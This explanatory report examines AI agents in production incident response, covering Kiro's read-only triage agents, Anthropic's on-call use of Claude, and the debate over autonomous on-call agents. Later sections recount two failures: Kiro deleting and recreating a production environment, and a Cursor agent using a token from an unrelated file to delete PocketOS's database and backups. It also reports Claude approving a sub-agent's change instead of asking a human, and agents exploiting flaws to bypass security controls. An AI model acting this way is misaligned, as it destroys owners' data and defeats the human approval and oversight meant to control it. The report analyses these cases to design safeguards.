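An agent that can't change production needs far fewer checks on its actions. The team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, has its triage agents investigate with read-only access, and a person decides what to do about their findings. Somarouthu (2026), a developer on the team, describes the system in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* on Kiro's company blog. The agents run on Kiro, which Amazon sells, so the post also serves as marketing. Kiro was also involved in an outage in December 2025, a separate case described later.

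### One session for each ticket

The team maintains the path that carries every chat request from Kiro's apps to language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Each region has its own alarms for availability, latency, caching and throttling (the refusal of requests above a limit). When an alarm fires, monitoring software opens a ticket. A dispatcher program that constantly watches the ticket queues then starts a separate agent session for that ticket.

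The lead agent in each session uses the strongest model available. It hands evidence-gathering to sub-agents on faster, cheaper models, and refers ambiguous judgements to models from three providers. The team coordinates the agents with Kiro's ordinary command-line program instead of writing special software. Text files set the agents' rules, tools and knowledge, and engineers review them as they would code.

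That program is one of the apps that send requests along the path the team looks after. A complete outage of Kiro would therefore stop the agents too, unless they have a separate route to their models. Both incidents that Somarouthu describes in detail were partial failures that affected a single model.

### The alarm at 2:33

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an availability alarm fired because one model's responses were stalling partway through. Such alarms at this service can result from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly set threshold. The evidence for each cause is in different logs and accounts, with different query languages.

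Somarouthu divides the investigation into five stages: the agent oriented itself, measured the failure, classified it, ruled out competing explanations and published its findings. The diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. According to the diagnosis, responses were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a production bug or the way capacity was scaling. The agent also recommended a next step and attached its evidence.

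The engineer had to read this brief, weigh the remaining uncertainty and type one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug." The agent had eliminated many possibilities but hadn't found the cause, so the engineer still had to choose between two explanations that called for different responses.

The agents carry out about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes, so this one was typical. That time covers only the diagnosis, which may come long before customers can use the service again. Somarouthu gives no error rate and no comparison with engineers working without the agents. Somarouthu also assumes that a human investigation wouldn't have started at that hour, but an on-call engineer can be paged at night. It would be fairer to compare the agents' time with how long a paged engineer takes to reach an equally good diagnosis.

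Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a similar speed for the team that maintains the company's automated testing and release system. Its agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Like the Kiro account, the report is a company's description of its own product and gives no accuracy figure, though it acknowledges that the agent isn't always right the first time. The Kiro team could measure accuracy by having engineers record the confirmed cause when they close a ticket, then comparing it with the agent's diagnosis. If the agent were wrong in 10% of cases, one month of tickets would be enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points.

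Somarouthu puts the cost at nine top-tier Kiro subscriptions. Kiro's *Pricing* lists that tier at $200 a month, so the total is $1,800 a month, or about $7 per investigation. The time engineers spend reviewing and correcting the agents' work would be extra.

### Errors from two cells

A week earlier, an alarm on another new model had looked like a model-wide capacity shortage. The agent used request identifiers to match each failed response to the record of where its request had gone. It found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two cells, which are isolated copies of the serving system. Somarouthu adds that the other cells had no errors, so the remaining 3.5% presumably had no usable routing record.

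A general shortage would have spread the errors more widely. The agent hypothesized that the cells had uneven quotas, checked this with its read-only credentials, and exposed a hidden bug in a system Kiro depends on. This could change the repair, because adding capacity for the whole model might do little for two cells with the wrong limits.

Bluesky's engineers lacked a breakdown by client that would have pointed them to the faulty service. The Kiro agent could build the breakdown missing in its own case because both sets of records contained the request identifier. An engineer could have done the same, but Somarouthu doubts that anyone would on a weekend night with dozens of accounts to search. The case shows that an agent can do useful work that people tend to skip, but the team chose the example, so it may not be typical.

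### What the agents may change

The agents connect to Amazon's cloud accounts with read-only credentials, so the cloud blocks any change they request there. Unlike a gateway policy, this restriction doesn't require anyone to predict which changes would be dangerous.

Somarouthu also reports that 96.9% of the agents' tool calls are reads. This describes their usual behaviour, and only the credentials and other controls limit what they could do. If each investigation used 100 calls, about three would be writes, or roughly 775 writes a month in total. These presumably include ticket updates, messages and proposed code changes. A mistaken ticket can't shut down a server, but it can waste another team's time, as misrouted incidents do at Azure.

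Every claim an agent posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check the evidence without repeating the whole investigation. But an accurate query can still support a wrong conclusion. In the case of the two cells, a correct count of errors for the whole model would have made a general shortage look likely.

Only people may resolve tickets or change their severity, and requests for administrator access are refused. These limits matter even though changing a ticket doesn't change production systems. If an agent wrongly lowered an incident's severity, the right people might never be called, and if it wrongly closed the ticket, responders might stop looking for the fault.

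Microsoft argues that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. Kiro's setup avoids much of this because the agent can read freely and the engineer makes one decision at the end. The repair still has to wait for that decision.

The agents have also begun to draft code fixes and new alarm thresholds, which a person must review. A new threshold needs as much care as a code fix, because raising it too far could keep the alarm from going off during a real incident. At LaunchDarkly, a software company, a second agent reviews the repair plan before a proposed code change reaches the on-call engineer. This review could catch careless mistakes before they take up the engineer's time.

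### Ten agents, one escalation

Because each ticket gets its own session, one incident can start many investigations. A faulty model might set off availability and latency alarms in five regions and produce ten tickets. Each of the ten agents could then decide to alert the same upstream team, which would have to work out that all ten reports were about the same fault.

Kiro's agents share a tracker that uses a conditional write, which checks for a record and creates it in a single step. If these were separate steps, two agents could check at the same moment, find nothing and both file an escalation. With the conditional write, the first agent's write succeeds, so that agent files the escalation. The other nine writes fail because the record already exists, and those agents don't file another.

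The tracker works only if the agents identify the incident in the same way. If one agent labels it by model and another by region, both may file reports. If the label is too broad, a second fault in the same model may look like a duplicate and go unreported. An agent could also crash after creating the record but before filing the escalation. So that the record doesn't block other agents, the tracker could delete it after a few minutes unless it contains a ticket number.

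### When three models agree

When models from the three providers disagree, the lead agent gathers more evidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) provides some support for this. On reasoning, retrieval and mathematics questions, a second model's surprise or uncertainty about the first model's answer identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

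Agreement is less informative because models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result was about 2.2 votes. Three models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

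Using different providers may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' individual rates of accepting false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If both rates were 20% and the errors were independent, both models would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read the models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that figure to 9.8% and 8.2%. The actual rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

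These tests didn't involve incidents. At Kiro, all three models may also miss whatever the lead agent leaves out of its question to them, such as the breakdown by cell.

### Choosing from 107 playbooks

The agents have 107 "skills", which are text playbooks, similar to runbooks, for specific situations. A session starts with only an index of them, and the agent opens a full playbook when it matches the ticket. According to Somarouthu, putting every runbook into the initial instructions stops working at about the tenth. By then, irrelevant instructions fill the context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Facts that every session needs stay loaded, and a searchable archive holds hundreds of past investigations.

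Good playbooks help agents in controlled tests. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Expert playbooks raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, though the gain in software engineering was only 11.6 points. Agents usually found the relevant playbook, and many of the remaining failures came after they opened it. But in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance fell substantially when agents had to choose which playbooks to load and some were irrelevant. Kiro's agents face a similar choice, because a fraud attack and a capacity shortage may produce the same alarm.

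After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or an addition to an existing one, and engineers review the draft. This is how the rate-limit playbook gained a step that examines each cell, on the night of the incident. The review is probably worth the effort. In three of the SkillsBench configurations, agents also wrote their own playbooks before attempting the tasks, and scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no playbooks. Some of those playbooks contained errors stated with confidence.

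Agents sometimes write playbooks at least as good as people's. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic method of improving playbooks that scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-curated ones. But each benchmark task has a test that determines whether the result is right. Incidents rarely have such a clear test, so Kiro's engineers have to judge whether a new playbook is correct.

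### How a wrong lesson spreads

When an engineer corrects an agent, the system stores the correction as a lesson and adds it to every later session. The agent also edits the document that misled it. The post gives no error rate, but Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs. That could mean 200 corrections in 9,000 runs (about 2%) or 900 in 2,000 (45%), and it excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

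The software that captures lessons used to accept whatever text was pending, so it stored some wrong lessons before the team fixed the fault. A wrong lesson can do more damage than a bad playbook, which affects only the tickets that match it. For example, if the software stored an unfinished guess that errors on new models mean a capacity shortage, every later session would start with that advice.

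Deleting the lesson may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can act on a faulty rule and then learn the same rule again from the record of those actions. At Kiro, the wrong lesson could lead an agent to investigate only capacity. The archived investigation would then appear to confirm the lesson, and a later agent could learn it from the archive even after an engineer had deleted the original.

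Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored the guidance they had inferred from past runs with agents that discarded it after one use. Discarding it raised success rates in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The tasks were simulated housework and online shopping. The agents also wrote the guidance themselves, so corrections from experienced engineers may be safer to keep.

Kiro's archive draws only on closed tickets, and only people can close them. This provides some protection, but *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) warns that human inspection won't keep every erroneous record out of an agent's memory. The team could limit the damage by recording which lessons each session used, as Wang and colleagues did in their analysis. If a lesson later proved wrong, engineers could find and recheck the investigations it might have influenced.

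Anthropic's agent automatically adds an entry to its lessons file after each incident and reads the file at the start of every new investigation. If a pattern appears often enough, the team adds it to the permanent playbook. Someone should first check whether the later cases are independent evidence, since the agent may have found the pattern again only because an earlier entry led it to look there.

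## Anthropic's reliability engineers, and whether agents should respond first

The engineers who keep Claude running at Anthropic also ask an agent to investigate incidents, while people still decide on the repair. In the March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a member of Anthropic's reliability team, describes turning to Claude before opening the monitoring dashboards. Palcuie mostly uses a single agent, but the talk raises the same question as the Kiro system about how far engineers can rely on a diagnosis they didn't make. Palcuie says no when people ask whether Claude could take over on-call duty.

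### Good at searching, unreliable on causes

Palcuie borrows a four-step loop from fighter-pilot training: observe, orient, decide, act. In an incident, observing means collecting logs, metrics and traces, and orienting means working out what they show. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at observing, because it runs many queries at once and doesn't tire of reading logs, but Palcuie doesn't trust it to orient.

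On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning errors. Claude traced them to image-processing code that had been live for weeks, and found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all had started that night. Claude then checked when those accounts had signed up and found about 4,000 accounts from the same period, created at nine a minute with the same email template. The other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Without that finding, Palcuie would have filed a bug with the API team and not contacted the account-abuse team during the holiday.

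In another incident, server software was crashing. A colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training had Claude read the logs. Claude found the file and line number of the crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

Claude did worse with a failure that happens often at Anthropic. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and caches intermediate results for the earlier tokens. If the servers lose that cache, they have to reprocess whole prompts, which takes computing power nobody had set aside. On Palcuie's charts, requests roughly double at the moment the errors appear. Each time Palcuie asked about such a chart, Claude answered that demand had grown and the service needed more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times.

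Palcuie doesn't explain why requests double. Clients may be retrying failed calls, as checkout does in the payment incident, in which case the failure would be causing the extra requests. More servers might absorb some of the load, but the cache would still be broken. A note in Claude's standing instructions can correct this one pattern, but Palcuie expects Claude to mistake correlation for cause in "the other 99 situations" too.

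The fraud case complicates Palcuie's division because Claude did more than collect data. It also interpreted the errors correctly, and better than Palcuie would have. One difference may be that on New Year's Eve it kept running queries that could have disproved its first explanation, whereas in the cache incidents Palcuie describes asking it to explain a graph. An agent that also had to check how often requests found their data in the cache might have avoided the mistake.

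### Agents first, people when stuck

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should take every alert first. Tane reasons that companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so ignore weak signals such as a 3% rise in latency. Agents can investigate with much less human attention, which would let a company run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. Tane also argues that agents now write most code, so production changes faster than people can work out what broke.

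Under this proposal, an agent closes false alarms and gives its reasons, investigates the rest, and fixes what it can. It pages an engineer only when it is stuck, and hands over the evidence it has gathered. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

The best support comes from another Anthropic team, which maintains the company's testing and release system. There Claude reads each alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page someone or wait until morning. Anthropic describes an evening when 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that someone had turned on a feature flag (a switch that enables a piece of software) that morning, and judged it safe to turn off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests were running again. A separate agent adjusts flags by itself during new releases. But a fault in this system mainly delays Anthropic's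 engineers, whereas the outages Palcuie deals with cut off customers.

Tane's proposal depends on the agent recognising when it is stuck. In the cache incidents Claude was confident in its answer, so it would have added servers and had no reason to page anyone.

More checks also create more work for whoever judges the results. Suppose the checks raise 1,000 issues a day, of which 10 are real, and the agent classifies 98% of each kind correctly. It treats about 30 issues as real, and 20 of those are false alarms. It also dismisses a real problem about once every five days, and nobody has a reason to read its explanation.

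Tane writes that "the only valid output of an investigation is a diff", meaning a proposed code edit that an engineer can accept or reject. That suits permanent repairs, but nearly four in five incidents in the Microsoft Teams study ended without a permanent repair. An outage usually needs a quick remedy first, and an agent that applies the remedy itself needs permission to change production.

Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent posts its triage of a team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks, and the team then counts how often the engineers concluded anything the agent hadn't. But if the alert fires 50 times and is real once, an agent that dismisses everything will match the engineers 49 times. Showing the agent's triage first is also a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people are more likely to agree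 with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A fairer trial would hide the agent's answer until the engineer had written down their own, and would include alerts that are often real.

Vendors are already moving in Tane's direction. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on a NeuBird product that makes an agent the incident commander, a role normally held by the person who directs the response. NeuBird's president says the product can prepare and roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. Nobody can review a patch in that time, so approval at that speed would have to come from a policy someone wrote beforehand.

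### A failed repair before anyone arrives

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane's post the day after it appeared. He treats an on-call agent as control automation, like an autopilot. Under Ashby's Law, a controller must be more complex to handle more states of a system. An agent is complex enough to handle many kinds of failure, but that complexity also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein points to the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to which unexpected behaviour by control systems contributed.

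Hochstein also cites recent security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls and finish their work. A colleague who did that would seem unreasonable. Hochstein expects stronger models to be harder to reason about, because their behaviour will grow more complex without becoming more human.

Hochstein accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about those they can't resolve, in which they attempt a repair, make things worse, and keep trying. In the payment incident, an agent might restart the servers, see latency fall and then rise, and add more servers until their connections overload the database. An engineer who joins at that point has to separate the original fault from everything the agent did, perhaps while the agent is still making changes.

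Much of this is preventable. A company could allow one failed repair, then have software undo it, revoke the agent's write access and page an engineer. It could also page someone whenever an agent starts a repair on an important service. Google's "Red Button", which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, would end a conflict over who controls the system. But these measures can't undo some effects of a failed repair, such as a backlog.

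People also make incidents worse, so agents and people should be compared on how often they do so and how long recovery then takes. Hochstein's forecast doesn't include those figures. In the Amazon outage described earlier, ordinary automation made the incident worse when failover acted on bad health checks and removed working capacity.

In an earlier post on the same blog, *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), Hochstein argues that a single agent will never escape fixation, the tendency to hold on to one explanation as evidence against it builds up. Claude's repeated diagnosis of a capacity problem looks similar. He proposes using several responders with different perspectives, human or AI, who keep a shared understanding of what is happening. Agents built on the same model may not have different perspectives, since models' errors correlate strongly in Kohli's tests.

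### Read-only access during incidents

Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a firm that advises companies on incidents, prefers to give agents read-only access (Salter, 2026, *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*). She reasons that write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous, and that an incident is confusing enough without an agent making a bizarre decision that someone has to undo. She considered an exception for trivial cases but decided against it. An agent could still help the incident commander work out whom to call, or who has been working too long and needs a break.

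The main objection is that payments keep failing while an engineer wakes up and reads the diagnosis, just as they do during an approval hold. Long's premise is also too broad, because restarting one server out of 20 can help and can do little damage if it is the wrong fix. It seems reasonable to let agents take a few such actions for common faults, where a team has tested how to reverse them. It also seems reasonable to keep agents read-only in severe or unfamiliar incidents, where Hochstein's scenario is most likely.

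Read-only access doesn't stop an engineer from following bad advice. If Claude recommends more servers and a tired engineer adds them, the result is the same as if Claude had added them itself. Long's rule therefore works only if the engineer can still tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

### Fewer incidents to learn from

That ability comes partly from practice, which agents reduce. Lisanne Bainbridge, a human-factors researcher, described the problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk by Reed, an incident manager at the financial company Chime, applies the paper to software. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the abnormal cases. Their skills deteriorate without use, yet they need to know the system well to devise a new response. The first people to supervise the automation can draw on what they learned doing the work by hand, but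 their successors won't have that experience.

Automation can also hide a growing fault. Reed's example is an autopilot that compensates for a damaged rudder until it reaches its limit and disconnects, at which point the aircraft suddenly veers. Repeated restarts can hide a memory leak in the same way.

Palcuie expects an agent that handles the pages to remove one reason senior engineers fix the causes of incidents, which is that they don't want to be paged again. Palcuie also expects junior engineers to miss the easy incidents in which they would have learned to enter a rollback command under pressure.

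*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) predicts that average recovery times will fall while complex incidents take much longer. The table shows how both could happen, using illustrative numbers for a team of six engineers over a year.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| 95 routine incidents | 1 hour each | 10 minutes each |
| 5 hard incidents | 8 hours each | 16 hours each |
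| Average recovery time | 81 minutes | 57.5 minutes |
| Incidents per engineer | about 17 | less than 1 |

A manager who tracked only the average would see a 29% improvement, even though hard incidents now take twice as long. Teams should therefore report severe and unfamiliar incidents separately.

The evidence for skill loss is mostly indirect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research showing that skills decay without use, and that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. This matters for diagnosis, which is almost entirely cognitive. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals who used AI reported getting worse at planning and checking work by hand. A physicist said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." None of this research measures how much slower an on-call engineer becomes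 after a year with an agent, so the doubling in the table is an assumption.

Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work and simulation. Kalache points out that US airline captains must train or pass a check every six months, and wants similar drills for engineers. Kalache's employer, Rootly, has helped build such a simulator, so the advice suits its business. The post's example also shows the limits of training. On TransAsia Flight 235, one engine's propeller stopped providing thrust and the crew misidentified the problem. The aircraft could have flown on the other engine, but it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

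Teams could also have engineers handle some real incidents themselves. In the example above, handling ten routine incidents a year without the agent would add a little over eight hours of disruption. Alternatively, the agent could make the repair while an engineer diagnoses the incident without seeing the agent's diagnosis. Customers wouldn't wait any longer, and the team would get an independent check on the agent.

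### When wrong advice costs more than right advice gains

Even an experienced engineer may follow a bad recommendation. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes that pointed out relevant data, or with both.

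According to Reed, participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was how much more concern participants showed for patients heading for an emergency than for the others, so a fall of more than 100% presumably means they worried more about the other patients.

AI advice with these effects can still help on average. If all advice is either very good or very bad, and its effects are at the midpoints (a 60% gain and a 108% loss), it breaks even when it is right 64% of the time and produces a clear net gain at 90%. But an agent's errors probably cluster in unfamiliar incidents, which may also be the most expensive, so an agent with high average accuracy could still cause heavy losses. The participants were mostly students judging patients, and experienced engineers might be better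 at resisting bad advice.

The notes did little to protect people who also saw a prediction, even when the notes contradicted it. The researchers said the prediction, a solid red bar, overrode everything else. Participants' performance varied less with the AI's errors when they saw only the notes. Kiro's agents attach evidence to every claim, but they also recommend a next step. This result suggests the recommendation may have more influence than the evidence.

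Engineers also have to judge how far to trust what they read. Long finds a colleague's short remark much easier to assess than an AI's "wall of text", because responders know which colleagues are usually right. Fluent prose removes some of the cues they use to judge reliability. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

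Slides from a 2025 USENIX conference on SRE propose that every change an agent requests come with a preview, a reason, a link to the ticket and a human confirmation, and that every claim have a citation. Claude's cache diagnosis could meet all these requirements. The preview would list the new servers, the reason would be a doubling of requests, and the citation would lead to an accurate chart. But the engineer also needs the best rival explanation and a measurement that can distinguish between the two, such as whether the cache failed before requests rose. If the agent has already tried a repair, the engineer needs a list of its changes and confirmation that it has stopped.

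### What an approval is worth

Requiring approval makes repairs safer only if the approver refuses a larger share of the bad repairs than of the good ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs, of which 10 are wrong. If an engineer can't tell which are wrong and refuses five at random, one in ten of the approved repairs will still be wrong on average, so the approval step adds only a delay and a record of who approved. If an engineer instead catches seven of the wrong repairs and mistakenly refuses five good ones, 88 go through, of which three are wrong.

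Reed describes an incident in which one of two parallel services, written in Go, lacked a feature that the Java version had. The responders didn't know Go, so they asked an AI to translate the Java code. The translation had no tests and they struggled to review it, but they approved it, and it caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the original incident two to three times as long, but acknowledges that nobody can prove it. Reed argues that the incident commander would probably have found someone who knew Go if the commander had known about the AI.

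A request for approval may also never reach a person. In another of Reed's cases, a developer told Claude to ask before changing a phrase in a program. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then approved that agent's work itself and told it to commit the change. To prevent this, a gateway outside the agents would have to verify that the approval came from a human account.

Better agents can make the people who check them less careful. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, summarised by Harvard, recruiters with a better AI worked faster and delegated more than those with a visibly flawed one, who spent longer on each application and verified the AI's claims. If an agent's wrong repairs fell from 10 to 5 per 100, but the share that engineers caught fell from 70% to 30%, the number missed would rise from 3 to 3.5 per 100.

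*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a review which found that experts also follow incorrect automated advice, and that training and instructions hadn't prevented it. A company can at least measure the problem by slipping repairs known to be wrong into drills and counting how many its engineers refuse. If the engineers approve nearly all of them, the company should give the agent only the permissions it would trust the agent to use without approval.

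## Two production failures: the Cost Explorer outage and the PocketOS deletion

An agent with an operator's permissions can do anything the operator could, including things the operator would never choose to do. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer went down in part of China after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in production. The Kiro team keeps its own triage agents read-only. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Each case involved a single coding agent, and nobody has reported either as a failure of coordination among agents.

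### The Cost Explorer outage

Cost Explorer shows AWS customers what they are spending. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to the service in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers allowed Kiro, the AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

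Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It said no customer had inquired about the interruption. In statements to reporters, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), Amazon also said that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do.

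Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in one of AWS's two mainland China regions, that an AI tool was involved, and that the engineer had more access than intended. Amazon calls the event brief without giving its length, and it hasn't publicly confirmed the 13 hours or the deletion. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, adds that Kiro acted through CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building systems from a written description, but gives no source.

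The Financial Times also said that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in the company.

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and, according to The Decoder, trained its staff. The Decoder sees a tension between these measures and the claim that the outage was simply user error. They seem compatible to me only in that any company might respond to a user's error by requiring peer review, but the requirement implies that one engineer shouldn't have been able to make such a change alone.

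### What could have prevented the outage

On both accounts, the credential allowed too much. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped Kiro. But Amazon hasn't said what the role was supposed to allow. If engineers on that team need permission to delete environments, correcting the engineer's role wouldn't have been enough, and Kiro would have needed a narrower role of its own.

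Separating production from test systems would probably not have helped, because nobody suggests that Kiro confused the two. Rehearsing on a copy of the environment might have shown how long rebuilding it would take.

There was no second approval, which would probably have stopped the deletion if the reviewer had seen that step. Kiro's own request for authorisation isn't a substitute, because the engineer who wants the job done is the one who answers it. The new rule, "peer review for production access", could mean that a colleague approves each change, or only that a colleague approves the engineer's access. In the second case, a colleague could approve access for a small fix and the agent could then decide on a much larger change.

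No published account mentions a delay on deletion. A delay can prevent an outage only if it keeps the old environment running, not just its data intact. The engineers could have got the same result by building the new environment first, moving customers to it, and deleting the old one some days later. Independent backups would have made little difference, because nobody has reported any lost data. They could have shortened the outage only if restoring data was what took the time.

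### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that on Friday 24 April it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

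To do this, the agent looked for an API token, which lets software identify itself much as a password does. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting storage. In a single request that took nine seconds, according to Crane, the agent deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume.

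The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored the newest backup Crane could find, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's recent customers were still paying by card but no longer had accounts in the database.

Railway later recovered the data, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026), but on Monday according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, Euronews, 2026). Time zones may explain the difference. Railway's chief executive told ABC that his team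 restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had publicly alerted him within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply, so most of the two-day wait was presumably for the right people to start work.

Many retellings of the PocketOS deletion get basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, while Leib attributes Cursor to Railway and places the deletion on Saturday. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls the credential an AWS key, which would lead readers to examine Amazon's access rules instead of Railway's. Farrant says the agent deleted the database and then the backups "for good measure", but a single request deleted both. Such errors are common. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 records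 of agent incidents against more detailed sources and had to correct 76.

### What the token and the interface allowed

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts. In it, Abdelwahab says the token was the broadest kind Railway offers, with access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also had tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token could be limited to one environment, so Crane's complaint that every Railway token was "effectively root", or able to do anything, isn't quite right. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

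Limiting the token to certain projects or environments might still not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab describes the tokens by the projects and environments they cover and doesn't mention any that permit only certain operations. PocketOS presumably needed a token that worked in production to manage the domains of a live service. If that token could also delete production storage, limiting it to one project wouldn't have stopped the agent. Crane also wants owners to be able to limit tokens by operation, and a token that could only change domains couldn't have deleted the storage.

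Deleting a volume was also riskier through Railway's API than through its dashboard. A person who used the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that used the API deleted the volume immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer with two conflicting volumes tried to remove one through the API and deleted the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer's post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the grace period and that the deletion was permanent.

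| Control | State at PocketOS | Would it have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential scope | Failed: a token for domains could delete storage | Yes, if the token could only change domains |
| Separation of production | Failed: an agent working on staging could reach production | Yes, if it could reach no production credential |
| Second approval | Absent: the API ran any request with a valid token | Probably, if someone other than the agent had to approve |
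| Delay on deletion | Absent from the API, present in the dashboard | It would have allowed a quick recovery |
| Independent backups | PocketOS's recent backups were on the deleted volume; Railway had copies elsewhere | Railway's copies saved the data, but two days late |

Cursor did have written instructions. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model produced it afterwards, so it's weak evidence of why the model acted. The rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command, so software that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion. Tallam's approach of attaching approval to a capability, such as "destroy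 stored data", would have covered both destructive git commands and the volume deletion.

A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it. Requiring the volume's name would have been little obstacle, since the agent had the volume's identifier and could probably have looked up the name. Crane therefore wants approval through a separate channel, such as a text message to the owner.

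### Recovery through copies the agent couldn't reach

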